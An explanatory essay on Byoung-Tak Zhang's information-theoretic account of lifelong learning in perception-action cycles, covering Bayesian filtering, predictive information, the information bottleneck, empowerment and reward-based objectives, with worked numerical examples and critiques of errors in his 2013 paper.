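# Byoung-Tak Zhang on the perception-action cycle and information-theoretic lifelong learning

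## Why Zhang studies learning as a loop between agent and world

Byoung-Tak Zhang is a computer scientist at Seoul National University who works on machine learning, robotics and computational models of the brain. He holds that researchers should study a learning machine as an agent that continually senses the world, acts on it, and senses what its action changed. This loop is the perception-action cycle, and Zhang often adds learning to it as a third step. In *Information-Theoretic Objective Functions for Lifelong Learning*, a short paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Zhang (2013) asked what such an agent should try to maximize over its lifetime. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so evidence about robots has to come from his group's other work.

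Zhang took his doctorate at the University of Bonn in 1992 and has been a professor in Seoul since 1997, according to his research group, the SNU Biointelligence Lab. Some of his earliest papers concern learners that choose their own examples. In Zhang's terms, a pupil with flash cards learns passively if she takes them in the order the teacher deals them, selectively if she picks out the ones she keeps getting wrong, and creatively if she writes new cards to test a hunch. He groups selective and creative learning together as active learning, and the early work he cites on it includes two 1991 papers he wrote with a colleague, Veenker, and one he wrote alone in 1994.

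When a learner chooses what to look at next, its decisions affect the data it gets. Learning and acting therefore form a loop, and explaining how the learner learns requires explaining how it acts.

### A fixed dataset and a household

To teach a machine to recognize cups, engineers usually collect, say, ten thousand labelled photographs, train a model on them until its errors stop falling, and then stop training. This method assumes that all the data are available before training starts. Zhang begins the 2013 paper with this assumption because it fails for a machine that has to operate in the world. Such a machine needs lifelong learning, in which data arrive in sequence over a long period and the machine has to revise and reuse what it has already learned.

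Suppose someone in the living room asks a household robot for the blue cup. The robot has what Zhang calls a memory state, m, which is an agent's internal model of its history and its world at a given time. This robot's m includes a rough map of the flat and a record that the cup was on the kitchen counter yesterday. The robot drives to the kitchen, and in the perception step its camera shows a counter with a kettle and no cup. In the action step, it uses what it sees and remembers to choose a move, and rolls half a metre to the left to look behind the kettle. It can already predict that the next image will show the cup if yesterday's record still holds, or bare counter if somebody has moved it. When the image shows bare counter, the robot lowers its estimate that the cup is on the counter, raises its estimates for the sink and the dishwasher, and perhaps starts to learn that cups leave the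 counter after breakfast. These changes update m, and the robot starts the next turn of the loop with the new version.

The robot's own movement produced the second image, and the kitchen changed while the robot was elsewhere. Neither has an equivalent in the pile of photographs.

Zhang points to two tensions in what should guide a machine like that. One is between short-term and long-term goals. Opening every cupboard now would delay the cup but make every later errand faster. The other is between gaining information and keeping the model simple. The robot could store every camera frame, or it could keep a summary that takes less memory and is easier to revise. Zhang adds that revision over a lifetime typically means restructuring the model, whereas traditional training only tunes its parameters. If the family builds an extension, the robot has to add the new room to its model, which it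 can't do by adjusting its estimates about the old rooms. *Embodied Intelligence (EI)*, a project description from Zhang's SNU Biointelligence Lab, makes the same distinction between AI that works on static datasets and agents with bodies and noisy sensors.

### From Uexküll to Fuster

The cycle is much older than Zhang's use of it. In the 1920s, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described a sensory-motor loop in which an animal changes its environment, the change alters what the animal perceives, and the new perception leads to further action, until the animal reaches its goal. NeuWrite San Diego's *Joaquín Fuster* (2012) recounts the loop's history. The idea reflected an older criticism of simple stimulus-and-response accounts of behaviour, which *Picturing Organisms and Their Environments* traces to the end of the 19th century.

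Engineers who borrow from Uexküll leave out much of his thought. He came to believe that the "machine theory of living beings" was fundamentally mistaken, and he used his best-known term, *Umwelt*, for the world that a living subject experiences. Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, argues that anyone who leaves out the experience misses what is central to Uexküll's project. Feiten grants that a thinner sense of the word is also useful, in which an *Umwelt* is just the part of the physical world that an organism can sense and affect. Zhang's theory needs only this thinner sense. His agent has inputs, outputs and a memory, and the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything.

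In *Cognitive Networks (Cognits) Process and Maintain Working Memory*, the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster (2022) credits Uexküll and traces the loop through the brain's cortex. An action changes the environment, and the senses detect the change. The association cortex at the back of the brain analyses the signals using perceptual memory. The result goes forward to the frontal cortex, which holds memories of actions and plans, and informs the next action. The loop has no fixed starting point and can begin with a plan, a biological urge, an emotional encounter or a sight.

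Fuster's own research concerns delays between perception and action. In a delay task, an animal sees a cue, waits while the cue is out of sight, and then has to act on what it saw, so it must remember the cue during the wait. Fuster argues that this working memory is long-term memory in a temporarily active state and has no separate store. He calls the networks of neurons that hold it cognits. Each cognit is spread widely over the cortex and contains an item of memory or knowledge.

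Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers temporarily disabled a patch of cortex by cooling it. Cooling areas at the back reduced both performance on delay tasks and the activation of cells at the front. Cooling the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired working memory and made cells at the back behave abnormally. These results are good evidence that the two halves of the loop depend on each other. They are weaker evidence for cognits, which remain Fuster's proposal and which he says would be refuted by reliable proof that a whole memory sits in one discrete spot. Zhang doesn't need cognits, only the loop and the idea that memory works inside it on every turn.

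Another engineer, Haykin of McMaster University, also drew on Fuster for the perception–action cycle, as Zhang did. Haykin's chapter *The perception–action cycle* (2012) starts from Fuster's definition of the cognit.

### What Zhang takes from the brain

In the autumn of 2012, a few months before the symposium paper, Zhang taught a graduate course. Its syllabus, SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Action-Perception-Learning Cycles* (2012), begins with the question "How can the brain learn so fast, flexibly, and robustly?" Zhang approaches this question by considering the brain's circumstances. A brain has sensors and actuators and lives in a changing, uncertain world, so it has to learn in real time and in small increments.

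His students read Fuster on the prefrontal cortex in the second week, Karl Friston, who holds that living things perceive and act so as to resist disorder, in the fifth, and Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani on the information theory of decisions in the sixth. Friston, Tishby and Polani all appear again in the 2013 paper. The reading list is therefore a decent guide to where the paper's ideas came from, though a reading list is weak evidence of what a person believes. The following spring Zhang taught a second course, SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Cognitive Neural Computation* (2013), on how the brain encodes, stores, recalls and forgets information. Its first class, on March 8, already included the topic "Lifelong learning with perception-action cycle".

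His Korean articles from the same period have similar roots. Zhang and Lee (2012), in *Cognitive Computing II*, write about machines that learn vision and language together, and cite Ernst and Banks's finding that people combine sight and touch in a statistically optimal way. Zhang and Kim (2012), in *Cognitive Computing III*, write about real-time prediction and decision, and cite Donald Hebb's theory of how experience builds networks of neurons. The references in *인간지능과 기계지능* ("human intelligence and machine intelligence", 2018) extend well into psychology and philosophy, including Jean Piaget on how children construct reality, Lawrence Barsalou on grounded cognition (the view that thinking draws on the brain's systems for perceiving and acting), and *The Embodied Mind* by Francisco Varela, Eleanor Rosch and Evan Thompson. They also include a 2005 article by Zhang, who used its title to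 propose a "hyper-interactionism" that would go beyond symbols, neural networks and dynamical systems, so he was thinking about interaction well before deep learning came to dominate the field.

Zhang takes from neuroscience a description of the task (learning quickly, from a stream of data, while acting) and a rough layout for a machine that does it, but he doesn't copy neurons. The equations come from sources named in the 2012 syllabus, which are information theory, control theory and Bayesian statistics (the mathematics of revising beliefs as evidence comes in).

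### The argument from mobility

That brains work in a loop is no reason by itself for AI researchers to build machines that do. Zhang's reason is an argument about evolution. He gave it in a report to the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which had funded a year of his robot work. In outline, Zhang (2017), in *Autonomous Learning in Mobile Cognitive Machines*, reasons like this:

1. People typically ascribe intelligence to animals and not to plants, and animals can move while plants do not.
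2. Mobility played a foundational role in the evolution of animal and human intelligence.
3. The brain came to learn rapidly, flexibly and robustly mainly in order to support movement, which kept its body alive in hostile environments.
4. The brain's main function is to make decisions and control the body's motion, and higher functions such as memory and planning evolved on top of that.
5. Therefore, anyone who wants human-level AI should study vision, language and other higher abilities in mobile machines and changing environments.

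Zhang offers step 1 as an observation and introduces steps 2 and 3 with "we hypothesize". He simply asserts step 4, with an "in fact", although it is at least as contestable as steps 2 and 3. He calls mobility foundational but only asks whether it is a *necessary* condition for intelligence. He concludes that studying intelligence in mobile machines is "important", but never says that other routes must fail.

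Zhang also had a practical complaint about existing AI. In the report he divides its history into rule-based systems, which can solve complex problems but struggle to learn and adapt, and statistical systems, which learn from big data but scale badly to complex problems. Deep learning had shown that richer representations help, but he judged it very limited in speed, flexibility and robustness for a moving agent in a changing environment. He saw mobile robots as the place to develop a third kind of AI.

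The comparison with plants is only suggestive. Animals differ from plants in many ways besides movement, and movement isn't enough to produce a mind, since jellyfish move and aren't thought to have much of one. The bigger gap is between steps 4 and 5. Even if planning did evolve on top of motor control, engineers may be able to produce it in other ways. Zhang does offer some evidence from his own robots: if perception, action or learning was missing or malfunctioning, the robot could hardly keep up its full abilities in the tasks it faced. But his team had designed those parts to work together, so we can learn from these failures how the robot depended on its parts, but very little about why brains evolved.

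Smith and Gasser reach a similar conclusion by looking at how babies develop instead of at evolution. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, they define the embodiment hypothesis as the idea that intelligence emerges from an agent's interaction with an environment, as a result of sensing and moving. Scientists can at least observe babies developing, but this evidence still concerns humans, and it is just as hard to apply to machines.

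Evidence has also come from machines since 2017. In June 2026 Zhang told the Korean reporter 진 (2026), in *한국형 제조특화 로봇이 美·中 패권 뚫을 무기...피지컬 GPT 선도해야*, that AI had so far learned from text and a few pictures, and not from the other senses. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported that month in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), adds that the earlier human work that the proof builds on had not received proper credit. If proving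 such a theorem takes intelligence, as it seems to, then a machine can have a great deal of intelligence without ever having handled a physical object. The answer to Zhang's open question about necessity is therefore no for at least one kind of intelligence.

A defender of Zhang can reply that mathematics is about the most favourable case for a mind without a body. The axioms do not change while the machine works, a failed attempt breaks nothing, and every proof can be checked exactly. In a kitchen the cup moves, the milk stays spilled, and the robot's information depends on where its sensors happened to point. Skill at mathematics therefore does not show skill in a kitchen. This reply seems right, but it narrows a claim about intelligence in general to one about competence in changing physical surroundings, which is far easier to believe.

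The objection also does not undermine the case for the loop. One of Zhang's examples in the 2013 paper is an agent that watches the stock market, buys and sells, and collects the payoffs. It has no body, but it senses, acts and learns. The mathematics requires only the loop, so the case for loops does not depend on the case for bodies.

### Entropy, mutual information, policy and reward

That mathematics uses four terms, and a coin is enough to explain all of them.

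Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has two outcomes with probability 1/2 each, and log₂(1/2) is −1, so its entropy is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits because its outcome is certain.

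Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Say that X is the toss of a fair coin in the next room and Y is what a friend calls through the door. If the friend always reports correctly, no uncertainty remains and the report carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the friend ignores the coin and shouts at random, the full bit of uncertainty remains and the report carries 0. A friend who is right nine times in ten leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the report carries about 0.53. And a friend who is wrong every single time also provides a full bit, since the listener only has to reverse the answer.

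A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given state, and it may be random. Researchers often write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. For the listener at the door, the state is the friend's shout and the action is a guess. Possible policies include "repeat what you hear" and "say the opposite".

A reward is a number that the agent receives from its environment as feedback, and the agent's usual goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the listener gets one point for each correct guess, repeating an accurate friend's shout earns 1 point per toss. Repeating earns an average of 0.9 with the friend who is right nine times in ten, and 0.5 with the random one. With the friend who is always wrong, repeating earns 0 and reversing earns 1, although the report carries the same one bit under both policies. The number of bits depends only on the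 coin and the friend, not on the scoring, which is why Zhang can write down goals for an agent that receives no rewards.

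## How the agent updates its memory and learns by observing

In his 2013 paper, Zhang asks how a lifelong learner can gain as much information as possible while keeping its model simple and easy to revise and transfer to new tasks. These aims conflict, as when the household robot must choose between storing every camera frame and keeping a summary. An objective function, the quantity a learner tries to maximize or minimize, determines how much of one aim the learner should give up for another. Zhang wants to know which objective function best guides an agent over a lifetime.

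Zhang divides the problem by what the agent can do. An agent that only observes, such as a program that forecasts a time series or tracks a moving target, has no control over its data. An agent that can also act can choose actions that teach it about the world, as a robot does when it maps a building while working out its own position. If the agent receives rewards as well, it has a task, such as reaching a destination or winning a game. The taxonomy is Zhang's own, but he takes most of the objective functions from other researchers and credits them. They include Rich Sutton, whose textbook with Barto he cites for the case with rewards. Zhang's symposium talk was scheduled for the morning of March 25, after an invited lecture by Sutton (AAAI, 2013).

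### Updating a belief

In all three cases, the agent learns by Bayesian inference. Before new data arrive, the agent has a prior, P(m⁻), which assigns a probability to each memory state. Each memory state is a model of the world, so its probability measures how far the agent trusts that model. The agent then takes an action a and senses s. The likelihood, P(s,a|m⁻), is the probability of that action and that reading if a given model is right. The agent multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which serves as the prior on the next turn of the loop. The agent doesn't have to keep the old data, because the posterior retains what it learned from them. Zhang calls this the hallmark of his framework.

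For an agent that only observes, he writes the belief in memory state mₜ at time t as α(mₜ) and builds it from the previous belief. Up to rescaling (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"), the formula is

α(mₜ) ∝ P(sₜ|mₜ) Σ P(mₜ|mₜ₋₁) α(mₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all the earlier states mₜ₋₁. The sum predicts the new state from the old belief, and P(sₜ|mₜ) corrects the prediction with the latest reading.

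Robotics teachers often explain this with the example of a door. The course notes *Recursive State Estimation*, which take the example from a textbook, start with a robot that assigns equal probability to "open" and "closed". Suppose that at each step the door stays as it is with probability 0.9 and the camera reads it correctly with probability 0.8. The camera reads "open" twice.

| Step | Calculation | Belief that the door is open |
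|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 |
| Camera reads "open" | 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) | 0.80 |
| Time passes | 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Camera reads "open" | 0.8 × 0.74 / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26) | 0.92 |

If the door could not move, the same two readings would have raised the belief to 0.94. The prediction step lowers it a little because somebody may have shut the door between readings. If the camera now fails, the belief falls to 0.84, then 0.77, and eventually back towards 0.5. This decay is correct because an old sighting of a door that people use is weak evidence about whether it is open now.

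### An error in the version with actions

Zhang then adds the agent's actions to the recursion:

α(mₜ) = Σ Σ P(sₜ|aₜ) P(aₜ|mₜ) P(mₜ|mₜ₋₁) α(mₜ₋₁),

with one sum over actions and one over earlier memory states. He identifies P(sₜ|aₜ) with perception, P(aₜ|mₜ) with action and P(mₜ|mₜ₋₁) with prediction. As a description of the perception-action cycle this is appealing: memory develops, memory guides action, and action determines what the agent senses. As a rule for updating beliefs, it has a serious flaw.

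The flaw lies in an assumption of conditional independence. Thrun (2005), in *Probabilistic robotics*, explains that two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, neither carries any information about the other. Zhang says he assumes that action and perception are independent given memory. That assumption gives

P(s,a|m) = P(s|m) P(a|m).

But his formula contains P(s|a) where this one has P(s|m). To get P(s|a), he would have to assume that perception is independent of memory given the action, which is much less plausible.

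The door example shows the problem with this formula. The robot knows that it has just looked, so it can drop the sum over actions. P("open"|look) is then a single number, say 0.5, whether the door is open or closed. The robot multiplies both of its beliefs by 0.5, rescales, and ends up with the beliefs it started with. If it looks at open and closed doors equally often, two "open" readings, or any larger number, leave its belief at 0.5. Keeping the sum over actions lets a reading affect the belief only by giving evidence about which action the agent took, which an agent normally knows already.

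Using Zhang's stated assumption would make the readings matter again, but it wouldn't give actions their proper role. P(mₜ|mₜ₋₁) contains no action, so pushing the door could not make the robot expect it to be open. Worse, if the robot mostly pushes closed doors, the factor P(a|m) would make the push count as evidence that the door is closed.

The standard filter in robotics avoids both problems by putting the action in the prediction step:

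α(mₜ) ∝ P(sₜ|mₜ) Σ P(mₜ|mₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) α(mₜ₋₁),

where aₜ₋₁ is the action that the agent took just before the new reading. Slides from a robotics course at the University of Washington work through a case. A robot believes with probability 0.4 that a door is open, and pulls it. Its belief rises to 0.74 because pulling tends to open doors. Its sensor then reports "closed", and the belief drops to 0.58. The action changes what the robot expects, and the reading corrects the expectation.

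This filter was already in textbooks by 2013, so the faulty line is easy to correct, and none of the paper's objective functions depends on it. Still, a reader who wants to program the loop should start from the standard filter.

### What a passive observer should optimize

The filter revises a belief within a model but doesn't select the model. A passive observer receives a series of states s₁, s₂, and so on, and looks for the model that best predicts the next state. Zhang considers three ways to define "best".

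The most familiar criterion is prediction error. The learner squares the difference between each predicted state and the actual next state, averages the squares, and picks the model with the smallest average. If a weather model misses by 1, 1 and 4 degrees, its mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6. The square root of that is about 2.4 degrees.

Prediction error measures how well a model is doing, but not how much there is to learn. If the tosses of a fair coin are recorded as 0s and 1s, the best forecast is always 0.5, and its mean squared error stays at 0.25. For a signal that is always 1, the error can fall to 0 at once. The learner would gain nothing from studying either one further, even though the coin's higher error makes it look like a hard problem.

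Predictive information treats them alike. It is the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence of observations, a measure that Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, develop at length. In a Markov chain, where the next state depends only on the present one, it reduces to the mutual information between two successive states:

I(Sₜ;Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ).

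Take a lamp that stays as it is, on or off, with probability 0.9 at each step. Over a long period it is on half the time, so without seeing it we are uncertain of its next state by 1 bit. Seeing its present state leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the predictive information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. For the fair coin the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, since the last toss doesn't help with the next. For the constant signal it is 0 − 0 = 0, since there was no uncertainty to remove. A lamp that strictly alternates has a full bit. (The formula that the 2013 paper prints for this case appears to lack one of the two probabilities in its denominator. Taken literally, it would give the first lamp −0.47 bits, and mutual information can't be negative.)

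Bialek and colleagues also prove that most of what we observe does not help us predict the future. The total information in a record grows in proportion to its length, but the predictive part grows more slowly, so its share shrinks towards zero. A record of a thousand steps of the lamp contains about 470 bits. If we already know the 0.9 rule, only the last state helps us predict what comes next, and it provides 0.53 bits.

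If we don't know the rule, the older observations matter again, because we can use them to estimate it. Predictive information then grows as (K/2) log₂ N for a record of length N and a rule with K unknown parameters. The lamp has one unknown parameter, so making the record four times as long adds one bit. Bialek and colleagues compared these cases in simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins. With a fixed interaction between neighbours, the predictive information levelled off. When they drew a new interaction strength every 400,000 spins, so that there was something to learn in each stretch, the predictive information grew logarithmically. With many long-range interactions, it grew faster still.

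A lifelong learner should care most about this growth, but the simplified definition, which uses only two successive states, leaves it out. Zhang gives the general definition first, and the simplification is correct for a Markov chain with a known rule, though an observer who already knows the rule has nothing left to learn.

A more basic difficulty with predictive information as a goal for a passive observer is that it is a property of the signal, so the observer can't increase it by learning. The lamp has 0.53 bits whether or not anybody is watching. Bialek and colleagues count it as an advantage that the definition doesn't depend on anyone's choice of model. Predictive information measures how much there is for an observer to find, and it can become something to maximize once the agent can change what it sees. The physically connected robots in the experiment Zhang cites in its support,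 by Zahedi and colleagues, did act.

### Choosing what to remember

A passive observer does have a choice about what to keep. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a method for compressing one variable while preserving what it tells us about another. Creutzig, Globerson and Tishby applied it to time in *Past-future information bottleneck in dynamical systems* (2009), by compressing the past and preserving what it tells us about the future. The learner looks for the summary that minimizes

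I(past; summary) − β I(summary; future).

The first term, to be minimized, is the number of bits the summary contains about the past. The second is the number of bits it provides about the future, each weighted by β.

Suppose a camera films the lamp, and each frame also contains one bit of random static. A summary that keeps both the lamp and the static uses 2 bits and provides 0.53 bits of information about the next frame. One that keeps only the lamp uses 1 bit and provides the same 0.53. An empty summary uses no bits and provides no information. Keeping the static is therefore never worthwhile, and keeping the lamp is better than keeping nothing when β is above about 1.9. A record of the lamp that is sometimes wrong would fall between those two. Changing β gradually traces a curve of the best possible trade-offs between compression and prediction. This objective comes closer than the other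 two to Zhang's original question because it includes both information and complexity, though it leaves out the effort of revising the model.

Zhang expected that a learner with this objective could extract the structure underlying its repeated observations. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) gave a good demonstration of this on a simple system in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*. They trained a network on 1,000 low-resolution videos of a swinging pendulum, showing it two frames at a time because a single frame doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving. The network learned a two-dimensional summary that matched the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the two quantities a physicist would use, without labels for either. The design partly explains this result, because it compresses the past and the future in the same way and assumes that the state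 changes only slightly between frames. *VJEPA* (2026) applies the same principle of keeping only what predicts the future to world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

Zhang also reports that the method captures the predictive structure "by the states of a dynamical system", but this needs qualification. Chung and Tiomkin (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck*, examine linear systems in which the effect of a past input on a future output depends only on the time between them. The standard solution ignores this constraint, so it generally produces a summary that no such system could generate. Engineers then have to force the summary into a valid form, which loses predictive information. Chung and Tiomkin impose the constraint from the start, which led to better estimation and control in their simulations.

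### Classification, regression and forgetting

Zhang treats the large part of machine learning that doesn't involve time series as a special case. In classification, the input (such as a photograph) counts as the sensed state, and the learner's answer (such as "cup") counts as the action. Regression works the same way, except that the answer is a number. The examples are independent of each other, so the learner can ignore their order. This mapping is legitimate, but it removes the interesting part of the loop, since the learner's answer has no effect on the next photograph.

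The order of the data does matter for real learners, which tend to lose old knowledge as they take in new data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, Adel (2025) describes the balance a learner must strike between stability (keeping what it knows) and plasticity (adapting to what is new). The 2013 paper never mentions forgetting and offers no mechanism against it.

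In theory, Bayesian updating could itself prevent forgetting, since each posterior becomes the next prior. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), Sanati, Lee and colleagues argue that a learner's own predictions contain no new information for it, so if training on them changes, on average, what it predicts, it must have lost information. They prove that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense. Approximate updating can forget, and ordinary neural networks did in every setting the researchers tested.

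In practice the guarantee is hard to obtain. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) gave a small neural network five simple classification tasks. The network classified every test example correctly when it learned all five together, but it forgot earlier tasks when it learned them one after another, with each posterior used as the next prior. The researchers had sampled the posterior with the most trusted method available, and they attribute the forgetting to the step that turned those samples into a new prior.

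Even exact updating can fail if the model is wrong. In another example from Kessler and colleagues, the data first cluster around −1 and later around +1, while the model allows for only one average. With Bayesian updating, the estimate drifts to an average near 0, which is wrong for both sets. By Sanati and colleagues' definition, this learner has forgotten nothing, but it can no longer do its first task. The door filter succeeded because its model included the chance that the door would move.

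So much depends on what m contains and how it can change, and Zhang leaves both open. He lists discovering and revising knowledge structures as future work. His version of the bottleneck may even encourage forgetting, because it considers only the next state and none after it. In July, knowing which cupboard holds the Christmas lights doesn't help a robot predict its next camera frame, so a robot that followed the formula strictly would have no reason to keep that knowledge until December.

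## What an agent that acts should maximize

A household robot facing a blank wall has nothing to learn, but unlike a passive observer, it can move somewhere with more to learn, such as the kitchen. For agents that can act, Zhang considers interactive learning and empowerment, two objectives that need no rewards. He then adds rewards and ends with a formula that combines several of these ideas.

### Interactive learning

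Susanne Still (2007), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, asked which model and which policy let an agent predict as much as possible while staying as simple as possible. In Zhang's notation, her agent maximizes

I({S,A};S′) − λ I(S;H) − μ I(A;H).

The agent summarizes its history of observations and actions, H, as S, then takes its next action, A, and observes S′. It tries to increase its predictive power, I({S,A};S′), the number of bits that the summary and action together provide about the next observation. As in the information bottleneck, the objective penalizes the bits of history that the summary retains, I(S;H), with weight λ. It also penalizes the bits of history that the policy uses, I(A;H), with weight μ. At λ = 0.1, another bit of memory is worth keeping only if it adds more than 0.1 bits of predictive power.

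Because memory and action can face different limits, Still keeps their penalties separate. If robots share their internal states over a weak radio link, for example, they need short summaries, but each robot may be able to carry out a complicated policy.

The letter S can be confusing because here it stands for the agent's own summary, while elsewhere in the 2013 paper it stands for the state that the agent senses. Still's notation avoids this by using z for future observations. If S′ meant the next summary, the agent could predict it perfectly by recording only its last action in each summary, without learning anything about the world.

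The best policies that Still derives for this objective balance two preferences. The agent favours actions whose results its summary predicts well, which she relates to control, and actions whose results differ from the average, which she relates to exploration. Reinforcement learners (agents that learn from rewards) often explore by occasionally choosing at random, but Still's agent explores even when its policy has no randomness.

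### Empowerment and a machine with three buttons

Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and the states that follow. In a state s it is

C(s) = max I(A;S′|s),

where the maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain it as the logarithm of the effective number of outcomes that the agent can bring about. If every action leads to the same outcome, empowerment is zero. Their everyday example is a goalkeeper facing a penalty, who stands in the middle of the goal because more of it is within reach from there.

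Suppose a machine has three buttons and four lamps. Button A always lights lamp 1, button B always lights lamp 2, and button C lights one of the four at random. The machine resets after each press. An agent that presses A and B equally often gets these results, depending on how often it presses C:

| Share of presses that go to C | Uncertainty about the lamp (bits) | Uncertainty left once we know the button (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
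|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 in 17 | 1.32 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| 1 in 3 | 1.65 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| All | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing evenly is worse than ignoring C, because C's effects are so noisy. But lamps 3 and 4 light up only after C, so pressing it occasionally gives the agent an extra effect it can recognize. The best mix uses C 2 times in 17 and creates log₂(17/8), or about 1.09 bits, which is the machine's empowerment.

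An agent rewarded for raw prediction error would instead press C forever, because it would soon predict A and B without error but could never do so for C. One remedy is to reward improvement in prediction, an idea that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces to a 1991 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Once the agent knows the odds for C, its predictions can't improve further, so it stops earning a reward for pressing C.

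On this machine, which always resets to the same state, the largest possible predictive power is also 1.09 bits. Predictive power depends on what the agent actually does, while empowerment depends on what it *could* do in a given state, so an agent can use empowerment to decide where to go. Such an agent would prefer this machine to one with only buttons A and B, even if it never pressed a button.

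Jung and colleagues tested this in simulation. At each step, their agent moved to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. With no goal or reward, it swung up and balanced a pendulum, and kept a bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment because the rider's actions have no effect.

Zhang's conclusion that empowerment "enables the system to keep alive indefinitely" goes beyond the evidence. Jung and colleagues use similar words to describe a *class of problems*, such as pole-balancing, in which the aim is to keep a system in a safe region for as long as possible. Empowerment did well on those problems because staying upright also kept options open, but staying alive can require giving up options. A robot that plugs itself into a charger gives up most of its options for an hour, and if it looks only a few seconds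 ahead, it will count this as a loss.

Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five possible actions, the agent has 125 sequences to compare over three steps and about 95 trillion over twenty. It also needs a model of what its actions do. Jung and colleagues supplied this model in most of their tests, but the agent learned it in a further pendulum experiment. For each task, they used trial and error to set the number of steps to look ahead, the length of a step and the amount of noise.

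### Rewards and the price of attention

With rewards, the standard objective is the value function, the total reward an agent can expect from a state if it follows policy π:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s′|s,a) [R + γV(s′)],

where the sums run over actions and next states. Each state is worth the immediate reward R plus the value of the state that follows, which the agent discounts by a factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, one point per step forever is worth 10 points. (The 2013 paper's version appears to omit γ. Over an endless lifetime, any policy that kept earning would then have infinite value, and the agent couldn't tell a good one from a mediocre one.) The related quantity Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following π from then on.

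Two policies can earn the same reward while requiring different amounts of attention. For this reason Tishby and Polani proposed an information cost, the mutual information between state and action. Their agent minimizes

I(S;A) − β E[Q(S,A)],

where E means the average and β is the number of bits that a unit of reward is worth. S is once again the state that the agent senses.

Suppose a robot hears "cup" or "plate" equally often and earns 1 point for fetching the right object. If it guesses, it uses 0 bits of information about the word and is right half the time. If it is always right, it uses 1 bit. Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling*, solve this kind of trade-off by making the probability of an action in a given state proportional to how often the agent takes that action overall, multiplied by an exponential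 of β times its reward. With information in bits, the exponential is a power of 2, so at β = 2 the odds of fetching the right object are 2² to 2⁰, or 4 to 1. The robot is then right 80% of the time and uses about 0.28 bits.

At β = 2, the robot's score is 0.28 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.32. Lower is better, so this beats both guessing and perfect accuracy, which each score −1. At β = 4, the odds that the robot is right rise to 16 to 1, so it is right 94% of the time and uses about 0.68 bits of information.

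Zhang says that the information cost lets a learner minimize its interaction with the environment or teacher, but the cost measures how much the learner's actions depend on the state, not how often it interacts. A robot that presses buttons at random all day, regardless of the state, has an information cost of zero.

### The combined objective

Zhang's last formula puts predictive power, reward and information cost together. The agent looks for the policy q that maximizes

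I({S,A};S′) + αV(q) − λ I(S;A).

Zhang calls this an "ideal guideline" for a lifelong learner. The formula comes from *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning* (Still and Precup, 2012), which also works out what the best policy looks like. Here λ sets the penalty for attending to the state when acting, which was roughly the role of μ in interactive learning.

To derive the policy, Still and Precup keep the agent's behaviour fixed at all other times and vary only its present choice, q(a|s). Suppose the agent makes action a slightly more likely in state s. For each unit of added probability, and leaving out factors that are the same for every action:

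- Predictive power rises by D(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) log[p(s′|s,a)/p(s′)]. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the results of a differ from the agent's average results.
- The reward term rises by αQ(s,a).
- The information cost rises by λ log[q(a|s)/p(a)], where p(a) is how often the agent takes a across all states.

At the best policy, the agent can't gain by shifting probability from one action to another. The net gain, D + αQ − λ log[q/p(a)], must therefore be the same for every action that it uses in s. Solving for q gives

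q(a|s) = p(a) exp{[D(s,a) + αQ(s,a)]/λ} / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because p(a) and p(s′) themselves depend on q, the agent has to start from a guess and repeat the calculation until it settles.

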